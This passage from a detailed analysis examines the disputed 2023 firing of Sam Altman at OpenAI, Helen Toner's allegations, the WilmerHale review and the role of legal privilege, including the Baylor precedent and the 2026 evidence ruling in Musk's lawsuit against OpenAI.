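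Toner had made few public comments before then because she was advised to keep quiet while the investigation was open. After leaving the board in November 2023, however, she posted on X that the decision had been about the board's ability to supervise the company, and that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work", as Fortune (2023) reported. This agrees with WilmerHale's later finding on the pace of development.

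### The Economist article and the podcast

Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist on 26 May 2024 that AI firms mustn't govern themselves. They wrote that if any company could have governed itself while developing advanced AI safely, it would have been OpenAI. But their time on its board had convinced them that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" (quoted in Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

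The former directors stood by the firing, citing the board's duty to provide independent oversight and protect the company's public-interest mission. *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (Kachwala, 2024) reports that they thought events since then were a bad sign, pointing to Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior safety researchers. The article also contains the phrase "a toxic culture of lying".

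Toner gave details two days later in *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024), a TED AI Show interview recorded some weeks earlier. She said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. She gave four examples and said there were others she could not share.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling the board in advance, she said, and the directors learned of it on Twitter.

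A former director said Altman did not tell the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, the company's venture fund, although he constantly presented himself as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. Journalists had already reported that he was the fund's main owner, but whether he had told the board remained in dispute.

Toner said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes on several occasions. The directors therefore had practically no way to know how well those processes worked or what needed to change.

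The last example was about Toner herself. In October 2023 she had co-published a paper for policymakers that seemed to favour Anthropic, a rival AI company, over OpenAI, at a time when the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI's use of data. Toner said the paper's content had nothing to do with the firing and that the press had overplayed it. The problem, she said, was that Altman then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. By then, in late October, they were already talking seriously about firing him.

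### What she offered in support

Toner published no documents to support these claims. Her account carries more weight than an anonymous leak because, as a director, she knew first-hand what the board had been told. But she was also defending a heavily criticised decision she had helped make. Her claim about safety processes is the hardest of the four to assess because she gave no dates or details.

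The Wall Street Journal had earlier reported a milder version of the attempt to remove Toner. According to its unnamed sources, directors compared notes and concluded that Altman had given one of them the misleading impression that another thought Toner should leave. Altman may have lied, or someone may have read too much into a careless remark. The directors had not published the notes.

The strongest evidence Toner described came from two executives, whom she did not name. She said they told the directors in October 2023 that they could not trust Altman, that he was creating a toxic atmosphere, and that he was the wrong person to lead the company to artificial general intelligence. They used the phrase "psychological abuse" and saw no point in giving him feedback, because they did not believe he would change. They also sent screenshots and other documentation of what they called lying and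 manipulation. Toner said that both had since tried to play down what they told the board.

This probably explains the "internal management challenges" that OpenAI mentioned but didn't describe in the summary. On 8 December 2023, the day Taylor and Summers hired WilmerHale, The Washington Post had reported similar complaints from senior employees and called them a major factor in the firing. Several of the people involved later testified under oath.

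Toner admitted that Altman could always give an innocent-sounding explanation for any single incident. She said the accumulation of incidents over several years persuaded all four directors that they could not believe him. That is a sensible reason for a board to lose confidence in a chief executive, who is its main source of information about the company. But a pattern like this is hard to demonstrate to outsiders, who heard four examples and could find an innocent explanation for each.

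She also said the directors had talked intensively for several weeks and told almost nobody except their lawyers, because they expected Altman to do everything in his power to stop them if he found out. Her account fits both the board's claim of "a deliberative review process" and WilmerHale's finding that there had been no full inquiry.

Toner also said that Y Combinator, the startup investor Altman used to run, had fired him. Paul Graham, who co-founded the firm, has denied this, saying that it asked Altman to choose between Y Combinator and OpenAI and did not want him to leave. Toner's evidence was weaker here because she relied on press reports, whereas she had been on OpenAI's board for the events in her four examples. Even so, the mistake, if it was one, gave her critics a reason to doubt how carefully she chose her words.

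### Taylor and Summers reply

Before releasing the interview, the podcast's producers sent Altman a transcript and invited him to respond. Bret Taylor replied instead, within a couple of hours, and the host read Taylor's full statement at the end of the episode.

Taylor was "disappointed that Miss Toner continues to revisit these issues", according to The TED AI Show's transcript. He said an independent committee had worked with WilmerHale on an extensive review, and he repeated the summary's list of concerns that had not motivated the firing. He added that over 95 per cent of employees, including senior leaders, had asked for Altman's reinstatement and the prior board's resignation. He said the company was focused on moving forward. He did not respond to any of Toner's four examples.

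Taylor and Larry Summers published a longer reply in The Economist on 30 May. They did not accept Toner and McCauley's claims about events at OpenAI. They pointed out that the prior board, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve, and that commissioning an outside review was the first thing they did. They stressed how many interviews and documents the review had involved. Taylor and Summers wrote that they had carefully considered Toner and McCauley's ample input to the review in reaching their own judgement.

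They also said that in six months of nearly daily contact with the company, Altman had been "highly forthcoming" with them on everything that mattered and had always treated his senior managers as colleagues, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024).

Taylor and Summers wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project to learn how useful its models were in conversation, and had built it on GPT-3.5, which had been available for more than eight months. The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members* adds their point that nobody could have foreseen its commercial success. This is a fair defence, because a chief executive who forgets to mention a small research release has committed a minor lapse, which nobody would remember if ChatGPT had failed. But Taylor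 and Summers were explaining why Altman might not have told the board, and did not deny the allegation that he hadn't.

Press accounts of the reply record no specific answer on the Startup Fund, the safety information or the attempt to remove Toner.

The best argument for Taylor and Summers is that they knew much more than their readers. They had heard the lawyers' assessment of dozens of witnesses, of whom Toner and McCauley were only two, and presumably of the executives with the screenshots as well. They still thought Altman should run the company. Directors in that position might reasonably decline to argue each incident in a magazine, especially when some witnesses still worked at OpenAI.

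Their other evidence, that Altman was forthcoming from December 2023 to May 2024, was weaker. It is relevant to whether he should keep his job, but the dispute was about how he had treated a different board in earlier years. He had also just lost his job, briefly, because directors doubted his candour, so he had good reason to be careful with the new ones.

The figure for staff support appears accurate, and it shows how badly the prior board had misjudged the company. But it is poor evidence about Altman's honesty towards the directors, because most employees had no way of knowing what he told the board. Toner also offered explanations for the support. She said that staff had heard the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned immediately, that some stood to make a lot of money from the coming share sale, and that people who had seen Altman retaliate against critics were afraid to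 oppose him. The fear seemed more plausible that month, after reports that OpenAI's exit agreements discouraged former staff from criticising it. But employees could also have signed the letter because they thought Altman was good at his job.

### Did the firing concern safety?

Most of what Toner said is compatible with the summary. Her claims about ChatGPT, the fund and the effort to remove her concern what Altman told directors, while the statements WilmerHale ruled out as a cause of the firing were those OpenAI made to investors, customers and business partners. Misleading a board can also directly cause the "loss of trust" that WilmerHale found.

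WilmerHale's finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" may conflict with Toner's statement that he had told outright lies. Both accounts could be true, depending on how strict a standard the firm meant by "mandate".

The accounts also differ somewhat on what the directors foresaw. WilmerHale found that they did not expect to destabilise the company, whereas Toner said they were sure Altman would do everything he could to oppose them. Perhaps they expected him to fight only until the vote, and did not foresee that nearly all the staff would then side with him.

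The claim about safety processes is the hardest to classify, because it depends on what counts as a concern about safety. An airline's directors might discover that the chief executive has been misreporting maintenance checks and fire him because they no longer believe his reports, even if they don't think any particular aircraft is dangerous. Those directors might honestly disagree about whether the decision arose from concerns about aircraft safety.

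As published by OpenAI, WilmerHale's summary referred to "product safety or security", which suggests concerns about a particular product. Toner claimed no such concern, and in 2023 she had denied that the board wanted to slow OpenAI down, so on this reading she and WilmerHale agree. If the phrase is read more broadly, directors who cannot get accurate information about safety processes have a safety concern almost by definition. Her account then conflicts with the summary, unless the lack of accurate information played little part in the decision to fire Altman.

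The narrower reading seems more likely. Toner described a general pattern of dishonesty, only part of which involved safety, and she might well have voted the same way if none of the false statements had been about safety. But safety was a large part of why it mattered whether the directors could believe Altman.

Taylor and Summers wrote in The Economist that the review had rejected the idea that "any kind of" AI safety concern had "necessitated" replacing Altman. This claim is much broader than the published finding about product safety or security. It is also a weaker denial, since a concern can contribute to a decision without making it necessary. As evidence they quoted the summary's sentence about product safety or security, which does not establish the broader claim. They may have relied on something else the lawyers told them, but if so they did not publish it.

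Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, doubted in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* that the Economist reply was written in good faith. He thought the prior directors had acted in good faith, because they agreed to step down and restore Altman when the alternative was the company's collapse. He believed they would not have done so if they had seen a safety problem grave enough to justify ending OpenAI.

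The charge of bad faith seems too harsh. Toner and McCauley had defended the firing alongside a warning about departing safety researchers, and many readers would have taken them to mean that the board fired Altman over safety. Taylor and Summers had good reason to correct that impression, but their reply did not adequately address whether Altman had given the board false information about safety processes. WilmerHale's finding about the directors' motives cannot settle this, because Altman could have misled them about those processes even if that was not why they fired him.

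### What readers could not check

In May 2024, readers trying to judge the dispute could confirm only that OpenAI had made GPT-3.5 available months before ChatGPT and that Altman had owned the fund. The records needed to settle the other points were private.

A reader would have needed Altman's financial disclosures to the board to judge the claim about the fund. Judging the claim about safety processes would have required comparing his messages or presentations to the directors with what the company's safety staff were doing at the time. The claim about the attempt to remove Toner depended on what he said in a few private conversations, so the directors' notes and separate recollections would have been the best evidence.

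WilmerHale could have examined all of this, since it interviewed the prior directors and had access to OpenAI's documents. The published findings do not mention any of Toner's four examples. Taylor and Summers wrote that the review had thoroughly examined the issues she raised. If so, the lawyers probably formed a view on at least some of her claims, and OpenAI could have published that view without releasing any interviews.

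The 30,000 documents might have contained proof that Altman lied about the safety processes, or an email in which he described them accurately, and readers could not tell which from the size of the review. Taylor and Summers were asking readers to trust their judgement of evidence that only OpenAI and its lawyers could see. Toner was also asking for trust, since she did not publish the screenshots she relied on. But she no longer had any say over what OpenAI released, whereas Taylor chaired its board.

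Toner criticised the company for not publishing the full results of the investigation, according to The Decoder.

### The OpenAI Files

A broader campaign for openness followed on 18 June 2025, when two American watchdog groups launched a website of documented concerns about OpenAI's governance, leadership and culture. The site, *The OpenAI Files* (The Midas Project and The Tech Oversight Project, 2025), covered OpenAI's planned restructuring, Altman's integrity, transparency and safety, and conflicts of interest.

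*The OpenAI Files* draws on more than 200 sources, including accounts from dozens of former employees, according to The Tech Oversight Project's press release, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It calls for OpenAI to keep its cap on investors' profits, put its mission first and accept robust oversight. It also calls for the people leading such work to meet an unusually high standard, with careful vetting for integrity and conflicts of interest.

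The groups were campaigning against the restructuring and openly criticized Altman. In the release, Sacha Haworth of The Tech Oversight Project stated as fact that Altman had "repeatedly lied to board members". The two groups said they had taken no money or direction from Elon Musk, Anthropic or any other competitor of OpenAI.

Nolan (2025) pointed out in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* that much of the material had already appeared in the press. The compilers worked from court complaints, news reports, social media posts and open letters. Collecting these made it easier to compare Toner's account with others, but could not reveal what WilmerHale had found.

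Some of the reporting they collected does support Toner's account. The journalist Karen Hao wrote in The Atlantic that Murati told staff in 2023 she did not feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI". Hao also quoted Sutskever as saying that Altman was not "the guy who should have the finger on the button". Both remarks closely match what Toner said two executives had told the board, which makes it less likely that she exaggerated those conversations. But a low opinion of Altman's fitness to lead is not evidence that he misled the board about the fund or the safety processes.

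Hao also reported that Dario and Daniela Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020, had described Altman's tactics as "psychological abuse", the same words that Toner attributed to the two executives. This further supports Toner's account, though Dario Amodei went on to run Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, which is a reason for caution. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment on the collection.

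## Legal privilege and the court dispute over the review, 2025 to March 2026

In 2024 Elon Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and others, alleging that they had abandoned the charitable mission he had helped to fund. As a plaintiff, he could ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand over internal documents, whereas campaigners could only compile what was already public. By April 2026 two claims remained, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, which US District Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers would decide with advice from a jury (Fortune, 2026).

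### Documents about the firing

In July 2025 Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson, who oversaw the exchange of evidence, ordered OpenAI to give Musk documents about Altman's firing, agreeing that they were relevant to Musk's charitable trust and fraud claims (Eslinger, 2025, *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit*). He also granted Musk's request for material on alleged conflicts of interest involving Altman and Brockman (MLex, 2025, *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing*). Neither article reports a ruling on WilmerHale's material.

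An order like this normally covers emails, messages and board papers from the time of the event. It doesn't normally cover a company's later communications with its lawyers unless the other side defeats the company's claim of privilege. Musk could therefore get many of the documents that WilmerHale had read without learning what WilmerHale concluded from them.

One example is a memo about Brockman that Ilya Sutskever had resisted handing over. Hixson ordered him to produce it, and in October 2025 Gonzalez Rogers upheld the order, as MLex (2025) reported. She wrote that OpenAI's board had reviewed the memo before firing Altman. OpenAI's summary gave no reason for Brockman's removal from the board, so outsiders could learn more about it from a document like this than from the published findings.

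### What privilege protects

Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. These can be spoken or written, according to a guide by Strassberg and Spillane, partners at the law firm Goodwin. An oral briefing to Taylor and Summers could therefore be as privileged as a written report.

When the client is a company, it is less obvious whose conversations with the lawyers are privileged. The leading case is the US Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). Upjohn, a drug company, was looking into possible bribes to foreign governments. Its lawyers sent employees a questionnaire, then interviewed the recipients and some others. The company voluntarily reported questionable payments, and the US tax authority demanded the questionnaires and interview notes. Upjohn refused to hand them over.

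A lower court had limited privilege to the company's "control group", roughly the senior people who would act on the legal advice. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that limit, reasoning that middle-level and junior employees can also get a company into serious legal trouble and often have the information its lawyers need. Privilege can therefore cover what ordinary employees tell a company's lawyers during an internal investigation.

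Legal privilege does not cover the facts themselves. An OpenAI employee who told WilmerHale about a meeting with Altman can still testify about the meeting, though OpenAI can object to questions about what the employee told WilmerHale. The privilege belongs to OpenAI, so WilmerHale cannot publish its findings without OpenAI's consent.

Work-product protection, by contrast, is meant to stop one side in a lawsuit from using the other side's preparation. It covers material that lawyers produce because they expect litigation, such as interview memos and chronologies. An opponent can sometimes get the factual parts by showing that it substantially needs them and can't reasonably get the equivalent elsewhere, but courts give stronger protection to the lawyers' own opinions.

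OpenAI would have a decent claim to this protection. Some investors were exploring legal measures in November 2023, and the SEC sent its subpoena the next month. But the review was also part of the deal that brought Altman back, and Taylor had presented it as a way to stabilise the organisation. In a 2017 case, a court refused to protect an investigation by Washington's transit authority because the authority would have carried it out without the threat of a lawsuit. Musk could have made the same argument about WilmerHale's review.

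### Baylor University's summary

A client that publishes part of what its lawyers found risks losing legal protection for the rest. Baylor University, in Texas, published findings in roughly the same way eight years before OpenAI did, and then spent four years in court over the consequences.

Baylor hired the law firm Pepper Hamilton in 2015, after the trial of a former football player accused of rape, according to the Texas Tribune (2017). The firm was to conduct an "independent and external review" of how the university had handled sexual assault. In May 2016 its lawyers presented their findings in person to Baylor's board of regents. One presentation, to a smaller group of regents, lasted about ten hours. Baylor then published a 13-page summary of the findings and ten pages of recommendations, fired its football coach and reassigned its president.

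A group of women sued the next month over the university's handling of sexual assaults. They asked for everything that Pepper Hamilton had received or produced.

Judge Robert Pitman ruled on the request in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Doe 1 et al v. Baylor University* (2017). The women argued that lawyers conducting an independent investigation were not giving legal advice, so Baylor had no privilege to begin with. Pitman disagreed, citing *Upjohn*. Baylor had hired a law firm to find out whether it was complying with federal law, and that was a request for legal advice whatever the engagement letter called it. (A Pennsylvania state court had decided the opposite about a Pepper Hamilton investigation at Penn State. Pitman found that ruling hard to distinguish but unpersuasive.)

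But Pitman also held that Baylor had waived the privilege by publishing the summary. Baylor argued that it had released only facts, not confidential communications. Pitman thought that by attributing 13 pages of findings to Pepper Hamilton's investigation, the university had revealed what it told the firm. Baylor regents had also quoted text messages from the investigation in a filing in another lawsuit. Because Baylor had told the public that the published findings fully reflected the investigation, Pitman held that the waiver covered the whole investigation.

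Pitman called fairness "the critical consideration". He did not think it fair for Baylor to release the parts of the investigation it chose and protect the rest.

The blog Presnell on Privileges (2017) went slightly too far in concluding that organisations cannot "half-produce" an investigation and expect to keep their privilege. Baylor kept work-product protection for its lawyers' memos, notes and presentations. Disclosing one piece of work product usually waives protection only for that piece. However, Pitman warned that he would reconsider the question if Baylor used the investigation to defend itself.

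In several court filings, Baylor then cited the investigation and the reforms that followed as evidence that it had taken sexual assault seriously. In June 2020, Magistrate Judge Andrew Austin of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas ruled in *Jane Doe 1, et al. v. Baylor University* that Baylor had waived work-product protection too. Baylor had offered to tell jurors about the investigation and the reforms without mentioning Pepper Hamilton. Austin wrote that this would force witnesses to speak in half-truths, because the regents had learned most of what they knew from the firm.

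The two rulings opened different parts of the file:

| Material | 2017 ruling | 2020 ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and data that Baylor gave the lawyers | Open | Open |
| Names of people the lawyers interviewed | Open | Open |
| Recordings of interviews | Protected | Open |
| Slides and notes for the presentations to regents | Protected | Open |
| Drafts showing whether Baylor influenced the findings | Protected | Open |
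| Notes that lawyers took during interviews | Protected | Protected |
| Emails among the lawyers alone | Protected | Protected |

Baylor said nobody had recorded or transcribed the presentations, so Austin ordered it to produce any other material showing what the lawyers had told the regents, including slides, outlines and chronologies. The regents also could no longer refuse to discuss a fact just because they had heard it from Pepper Hamilton. Presenting the findings orally had made them harder to reconstruct but did not exempt them from disclosure once Baylor lost its protection.

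The women also suspected that Pepper Hamilton had written a full report, and had found references to a "draft report" in emails and billing records that Baylor did not produce until 2019. Leslie Gomez, one of the two lawyers who led the investigation, testified that these referred to internal material and that no narrative report existed beyond the published findings. Three years after the presentations, Pitman made no finding on whether a report existed and told the women they could raise the matter again, according to the ABA Journal's *Judge sanctions BigLaw firm for missing deadline to turn over discovery materials*.

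### Had OpenAI waived its privilege?

Both Baylor rulings came from a trial court in Texas, so Gonzalez Rogers, in California, did not have to follow them. Austin wrote that his decision rested on "narrow and unique facts" and did not mean that every university that hires lawyers to investigate gives up its protection. In 2025 another federal court contrasted the two rulings and linked the later, broader waiver to Baylor's repeated use of the investigation to defend itself, as McGuireWoods (2025) explained.

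OpenAI had also disclosed far less than Baylor. The findings it disclosed fill one paragraph, with no witness names or quoted messages. Pitman distinguished Baylor's summary from passing references to legal advice, such as a company's email saying that its attorney had confirmed the company was not infringing a rival's rights. The court in that case had found no waiver.

OpenAI's paragraph falls somewhere between the two. It contains specific conclusions, attributed to WilmerHale, about why the directors acted and what they expected to happen. Taylor and Summers later used the review in The Economist to reject a broader claim about safety. The summary's shortness frustrated readers, but it was probably OpenAI's best protection against a waiver. A judge could still reasonably find that OpenAI had waived privilege over some of WilmerHale's advice, though a waiver as wide as Baylor's seems unlikely.

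### Why Musk wanted the findings kept out

In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers sent Musk's case to trial. OpenAI called the suit baseless and part of a pattern of harassment, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. On 24 February Musk's lawyers filed a motion in limine, a request for a pretrial ruling on evidence, asking her to keep WilmerHale's investigation and findings from the jury.

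Musk was trying to discredit Altman, yet he wanted jurors to hear less about the investigation of him. OpenAI stood to gain from the published findings. Jurors would have learned that a well-known law firm had examined the firing, that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and that the board had then declared full confidence in him. Many would probably have understood this as an acquittal, as much of the press did in 2024.

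Musk's lawyers could not easily challenge the review. To show that WilmerHale had asked the wrong questions or missed an important witness, they would have needed the interview notes, the instructions from Taylor and Summers, and the full findings. Musk argued that OpenAI planned to present a one-sided summary while limiting scrutiny of the review's scope and independence, according to PYMNTS's *Musk Moves to Exclude Law Firm's OpenAI Probe From Jury* (2026). He also argued that jurors might defer to WilmerHale's reputation instead of weighing the facts themselves.

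He also objected that OpenAI had made "selective privilege disclosures" and that the material contained hearsay, meaning statements made outside court and offered as proof of what they assert. A press release about what lawyers concluded from what witnesses told them contains several layers of hearsay. The privilege objection suggests that OpenAI had withheld at least some of WilmerHale's material during the exchange of evidence.

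Musk could instead have argued, as the women suing Baylor did, that OpenAI could not rely on the review without disclosing the file. That might have produced interview records and notes of the briefings, but it would have meant a long dispute over privilege two months before the trial. Keeping the findings out was quicker and safer. The disadvantage for him was that jurors would not learn that WilmerHale had found that the prior board's statement about Altman's lack of candour accurately described its reasons.

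### The order of 25 March 2026

Gonzalez Rogers heard the arguments on 13 March and twelve days later granted Musk's motion in part and denied it in part (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Pretrial Order No. 2*, 2026).

The judge allowed witnesses to testify that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about the firing, but barred defence witnesses from testifying that a prominent law firm had conducted an independent investigation on which OpenAI relied. OpenAI also could not use the investigation's scope or nature to strengthen its case.

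She reasoned that organisations rely on their lawyers' advice all the time, so a general statement that OpenAI had done so would be "neither surprising nor controversial". But if OpenAI told jurors how thorough or independent the review had been, Musk would be entitled to contest that description, and the court would need a "mini-trial on the investigation itself".

She also saw no basis for admitting the five exhibits attached to Musk's motion. They were a set of resolutions for adoption, the press release announcing the review's results, two sets of emails about media coverage, and a social media post by Mira Murati. None was a written WilmerHale report, although PYMNTS had referred to an unpublished one. The absence of a report from the exhibits is only weak evidence that none existed, because OpenAI could have withheld it as privileged.

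The ruling allowed either side to ask the judge, away from the jury, to reconsider the ban if the other side "opens the door". For example, if Altman had testified that independent investigators had cleared him, Musk's lawyers could have asked for permission to question him about the review. Either side could also use excluded evidence to challenge a witness's credibility, after discussing it with the judge. *Ketamine, WilmerHale Probe Off Limits In Musk-OpenAI Trial* (Atkins, 2026) gives the gist of the ruling, but "off limits" is slightly too strong.

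Gonzalez Rogers did not find that the review was biased or poorly done. She did not rule on whether OpenAI had waived privilege, and she did not order it to release anything. Musk had asked for exclusion, so the order did not make any more of WilmerHale's findings public.

The judge set similar limits on evidence from sources other than OpenAI's lawyers. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had reviewed OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 and had not objected to it. She let OpenAI's witnesses mention that the company had negotiated with them, but not what the officials decided, because nobody from either office would be there for Musk to cross-examine. At OpenAI's request, she excluded a Wall Street Journal article about the firing as hearsay. But she allowed testimony from Toner and McCauley about their own article in The Economist, since they had written it and could answer questions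 about it.

The jury would therefore hear about the firing mainly from people who had taken part in it. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were all due to testify, according to Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk’s Ketamine Use Can’t Be Probed in OpenAI Fraud Trial*.

Gonzalez Rogers and Austin resolved similar problems in opposite ways. Austin ordered Baylor to disclose its investigation file because the investigation was so central to Baylor's defence that jurors could hardly judge the case without it. Musk's case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, which a jury could consider without knowing WilmerHale's view of Altman's firing in 2023, so Gonzalez Rogers could bar OpenAI from using the review.

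### The case for confidentiality

Defenders of secrecy usually argue that witnesses talk more freely in private. In *Upjohn*, the U.S. Supreme Court said the purpose of attorney-client privilege is to encourage "full and frank communication". Without the privilege, a company might prefer not to investigate at all.

This argument only partly applies to OpenAI, because privilege keeps a witness's account from outsiders but not from the witness's employer. OpenAI could have published the lawyers' main factual findings without naming the employees who supplied them, although in a small group of executives it would often be easy to guess who they were.

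The legal risks are a better reason for caution, and they did not come only from investors and the SEC. Anyone the company publicly accused of lying could have sued for defamation. Truth is a defence, but OpenAI might have had to prove its case with testimony from the witnesses it wanted to protect. It would have run the same risk if it had cleared Altman by publicly blaming a former director.

Baylor's experience also gives companies a reason to publish as little as they can, so courts that punish partial disclosure too harshly may lead companies to disclose less. The university released 23 pages and later had to open much of its lawyers' file. Its list of documents withheld on various grounds had more than 23,000 entries by early 2020. A lawyer advising OpenAI in March 2024 could have cited that case and recommended publishing a single cautious paragraph, even if Altman had done nothing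 wrong.

The reply is that a company can keep its lawyers' findings private, but then it shouldn't cite them to win an argument. OpenAI wanted the benefit of WilmerHale's reputation without letting anyone test the work behind it. OpenAI remained free to do this in the press, though Gonzalez Rogers could stop it from doing so in front of a jury.

This objection is weaker against the original summary, because staff and investors knew that WilmerHale was investigating and OpenAI could hardly have ended the review without telling them anything. It is much stronger against Taylor and Summers's replies to Toner in May 2024. The two directors could have answered her specific claims from OpenAI's own records, which would have put less of the lawyers' advice at risk, or said that they disagreed without mentioning WilmerHale.

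## The 2026 reporting that nothing was put in writing

On 25 March 2026, Gonzalez Rogers ordered that WilmerHale's investigation be kept from the jury. Twelve days later, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker that the firm had never written up its findings. Their article is mostly about Altman's honesty. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), a short item published the same day as the article, does not mention the review.

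Farrow said more about this in a podcast interview later that month, *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*. He said that he and Marantz had confirmed that the findings were delivered only in oral briefings. According to Farrow, Taylor and Summers, the two directors who oversaw the review, received them. He said that many legal experts he spoke to found this extraordinary and that many people at OpenAI were shocked.

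Farrow and Marantz worked on the article for a year and a half and interviewed more than a hundred people. They also spoke to Altman more than a dozen times, according to WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*. Farrow did not say how many of these people told them about the oral briefings. Few people could have known first-hand, perhaps only Taylor, Summers, the WilmerHale lawyers and some of OpenAI's own lawyers.

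The claim that nothing was put in writing still looks solid. When OpenAI announced the results in March 2024, it mentioned briefings but no written report. When the journalists later asked Altman who had heard the oral briefings, he answered, and nothing in their account suggests he told them that a written report existed.

OpenAI seems to have no document in which the lawyers explain what they concluded and on what evidence, but the review must have left some written records. Lawyers who interview dozens of people take notes, and someone had to draft the summary. Baylor's regents also heard their lawyers' findings in person, yet a judge ordered the university to hand over slides and outlines.

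### The "report" in the 2024 coverage

News coverage in March 2024 gave readers reason to think that a written report existed. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) said that the lawyers "submitted their report today" and that OpenAI had not published it. An Associated Press story in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald also said that OpenAI had not released the full report. The Japan Times (2024) reported that "a report based on a monthslong investigation" had cleared Altman of any wrongdoing that would have required his firing.

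None of these outlets quoted the supposed report or gave its length. The Japan Times probably meant OpenAI's own summary, since it then quoted from that summary. OODA Loop's version is harder to dismiss because it describes lawyers submitting something on a particular day, but a journalist might well write that about lawyers who had just given their last briefing.

The word "report" in a 2024 news story is very weak evidence that a document existed, because even the two journalists who revealed that there was no written report used the word loosely. Farrow spoke of "the WilmerHale report" while explaining that the findings were never on paper, and the New Yorker article, in a passage that thezvi quotes, mentions questions about "the integrity of the report".

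OpenAI never claimed to have a written report, but its wording suggested that one existed. It released a "summary of findings", which most people would assume was based on a longer text. It also wrote that the Special Committee had made its recommendation "after reviewing the WilmerHale findings", which sounds as if the directors read them, although they could have heard them instead. OpenAI doesn't seem to have made much effort to correct the impression, since PYMNTS was still referring to an unpublished report in 2026.

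### What the lawyers were looking for

The New Yorker article also includes complaints about the inquiry's scope. According to eDiscovery Today's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future. Ruh-Roh!* (2026), employees called the inquiry a "hunt for clear criminality", meant to acquit Altman rather than examine his integrity. Thezvi takes the article to show that Altman got Taylor and Summers to drop a promised look at his earlier conduct and consider only specific possible crimes.

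Neither writer says how many people complained, or how those people knew what the committee had told its lawyers. Most employees would never have seen those instructions. Thezvi's summary of someone else's article is weak evidence for the serious charge that Altman personally talked the two directors into narrowing the inquiry.

In March 2024, a commenter on *An OA update* wrote that they had heard the investigation was "narrowly scoped to the firing". This is anonymous hearsay, but the 2026 article cannot have influenced it. It also describes a different limit from looking only for crimes. Lawyers studying only the firing could still examine every lie that contributed to it, including those that broke no law. Lawyers looking only for crimes could ignore such lies, even if they went back ten years.

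The second limit would matter more, because hardly any of the conduct that Farrow and Marantz describe is criminal. They drew on about seventy pages of Slack messages and personnel documents that Ilya Sutskever had compiled for the prior board, and on more than 200 pages of Dario Amodei's private notes. They wrote that neither collection contains a smoking gun. The incidents are mostly small, such as Altman allegedly offering two people the same job and telling contradictory stories about who would appear on a live stream.

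Other allegations are more serious. According to passages that thezvi quotes, Microsoft released an early version of ChatGPT in India without completing a required safety review. Altman did not mention this during many hours of briefing the board, and Tasha McCauley learned of it from an employee who pulled her aside as she left the meeting. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the journalists on the record that the breach was "just kind of completely ignored". If that is right, Altman's omission would give a safety-minded director reason to stop trusting him, but a lawyer looking for crimes could truthfully report finding none.

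But WilmerHale seems to have looked for more than crimes. The published findings include conclusions about the prior directors' motives, their haste and the accuracy of their announcement, and the firm needed none of these to decide whether Altman had broken the law. OpenAI said the firm had also looked at management and governance issues, so the lawyers probably heard the ordinary complaints about Altman's honesty.

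The criticism fits the last step of the review better. Whatever facts the lawyers had gathered, OpenAI published the conclusion that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and little short of a crime would mandate it. Employees who had expected a finding on whether he told the truth could reasonably feel that the company had asked a different question.

### Who heard the briefings

Farrow and Marantz asked Altman whether anyone besides Taylor and Summers had received the findings. He said he believed all the directors who joined after his reinstatement had received the oral briefings. A person with direct knowledge of the situation told the journalists that this was "an absolute, outright lie".

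That quotation comes from one person, whom the journalists did not name. Farrow gave it some support in an interview. He said that Altman's statement did appear to be untrue and that some board members were already objecting that the briefing should have happened, which they would not have done if they had been briefed.

OpenAI's 2024 wording also favours the denial. The company wrote that the Special Committee had expressed full confidence in Altman "with knowledge of the review's findings". It did not use that phrase for the full board, which acted on the committee's recommendation and on "the record developed by WilmerHale". The difference is small and may mean nothing, but a careful lawyer would write it this way if only two directors had heard the details. The wording also leaves open how much Adam D'Angelo knew when he joined the unanimous endorsement.

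The timing makes Altman's version harder to accept. Three of the later directors joined on the day OpenAI announced that the review was over. Three more joined between June 2024 and January 2025: Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency; Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University; and Adebayo Ogunlesi, an infrastructure investor. If Altman is right about all of them, someone must have repeated the briefing several times for directors who no longer had a decision to make about the review.

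Even if Altman's statement was false, he may not have been lying. The anonymous source may know who attended the briefings without knowing what Altman believed about them. Altman was the subject of the review, so a well-run committee would have kept him out of the briefings and told him little about who attended. Farrow allowed that Altman may have been misinformed. The less charitable view is that Altman had sat on the board with these people for two years, was talking to journalists who were checking his honesty, and could have asked before he answered.

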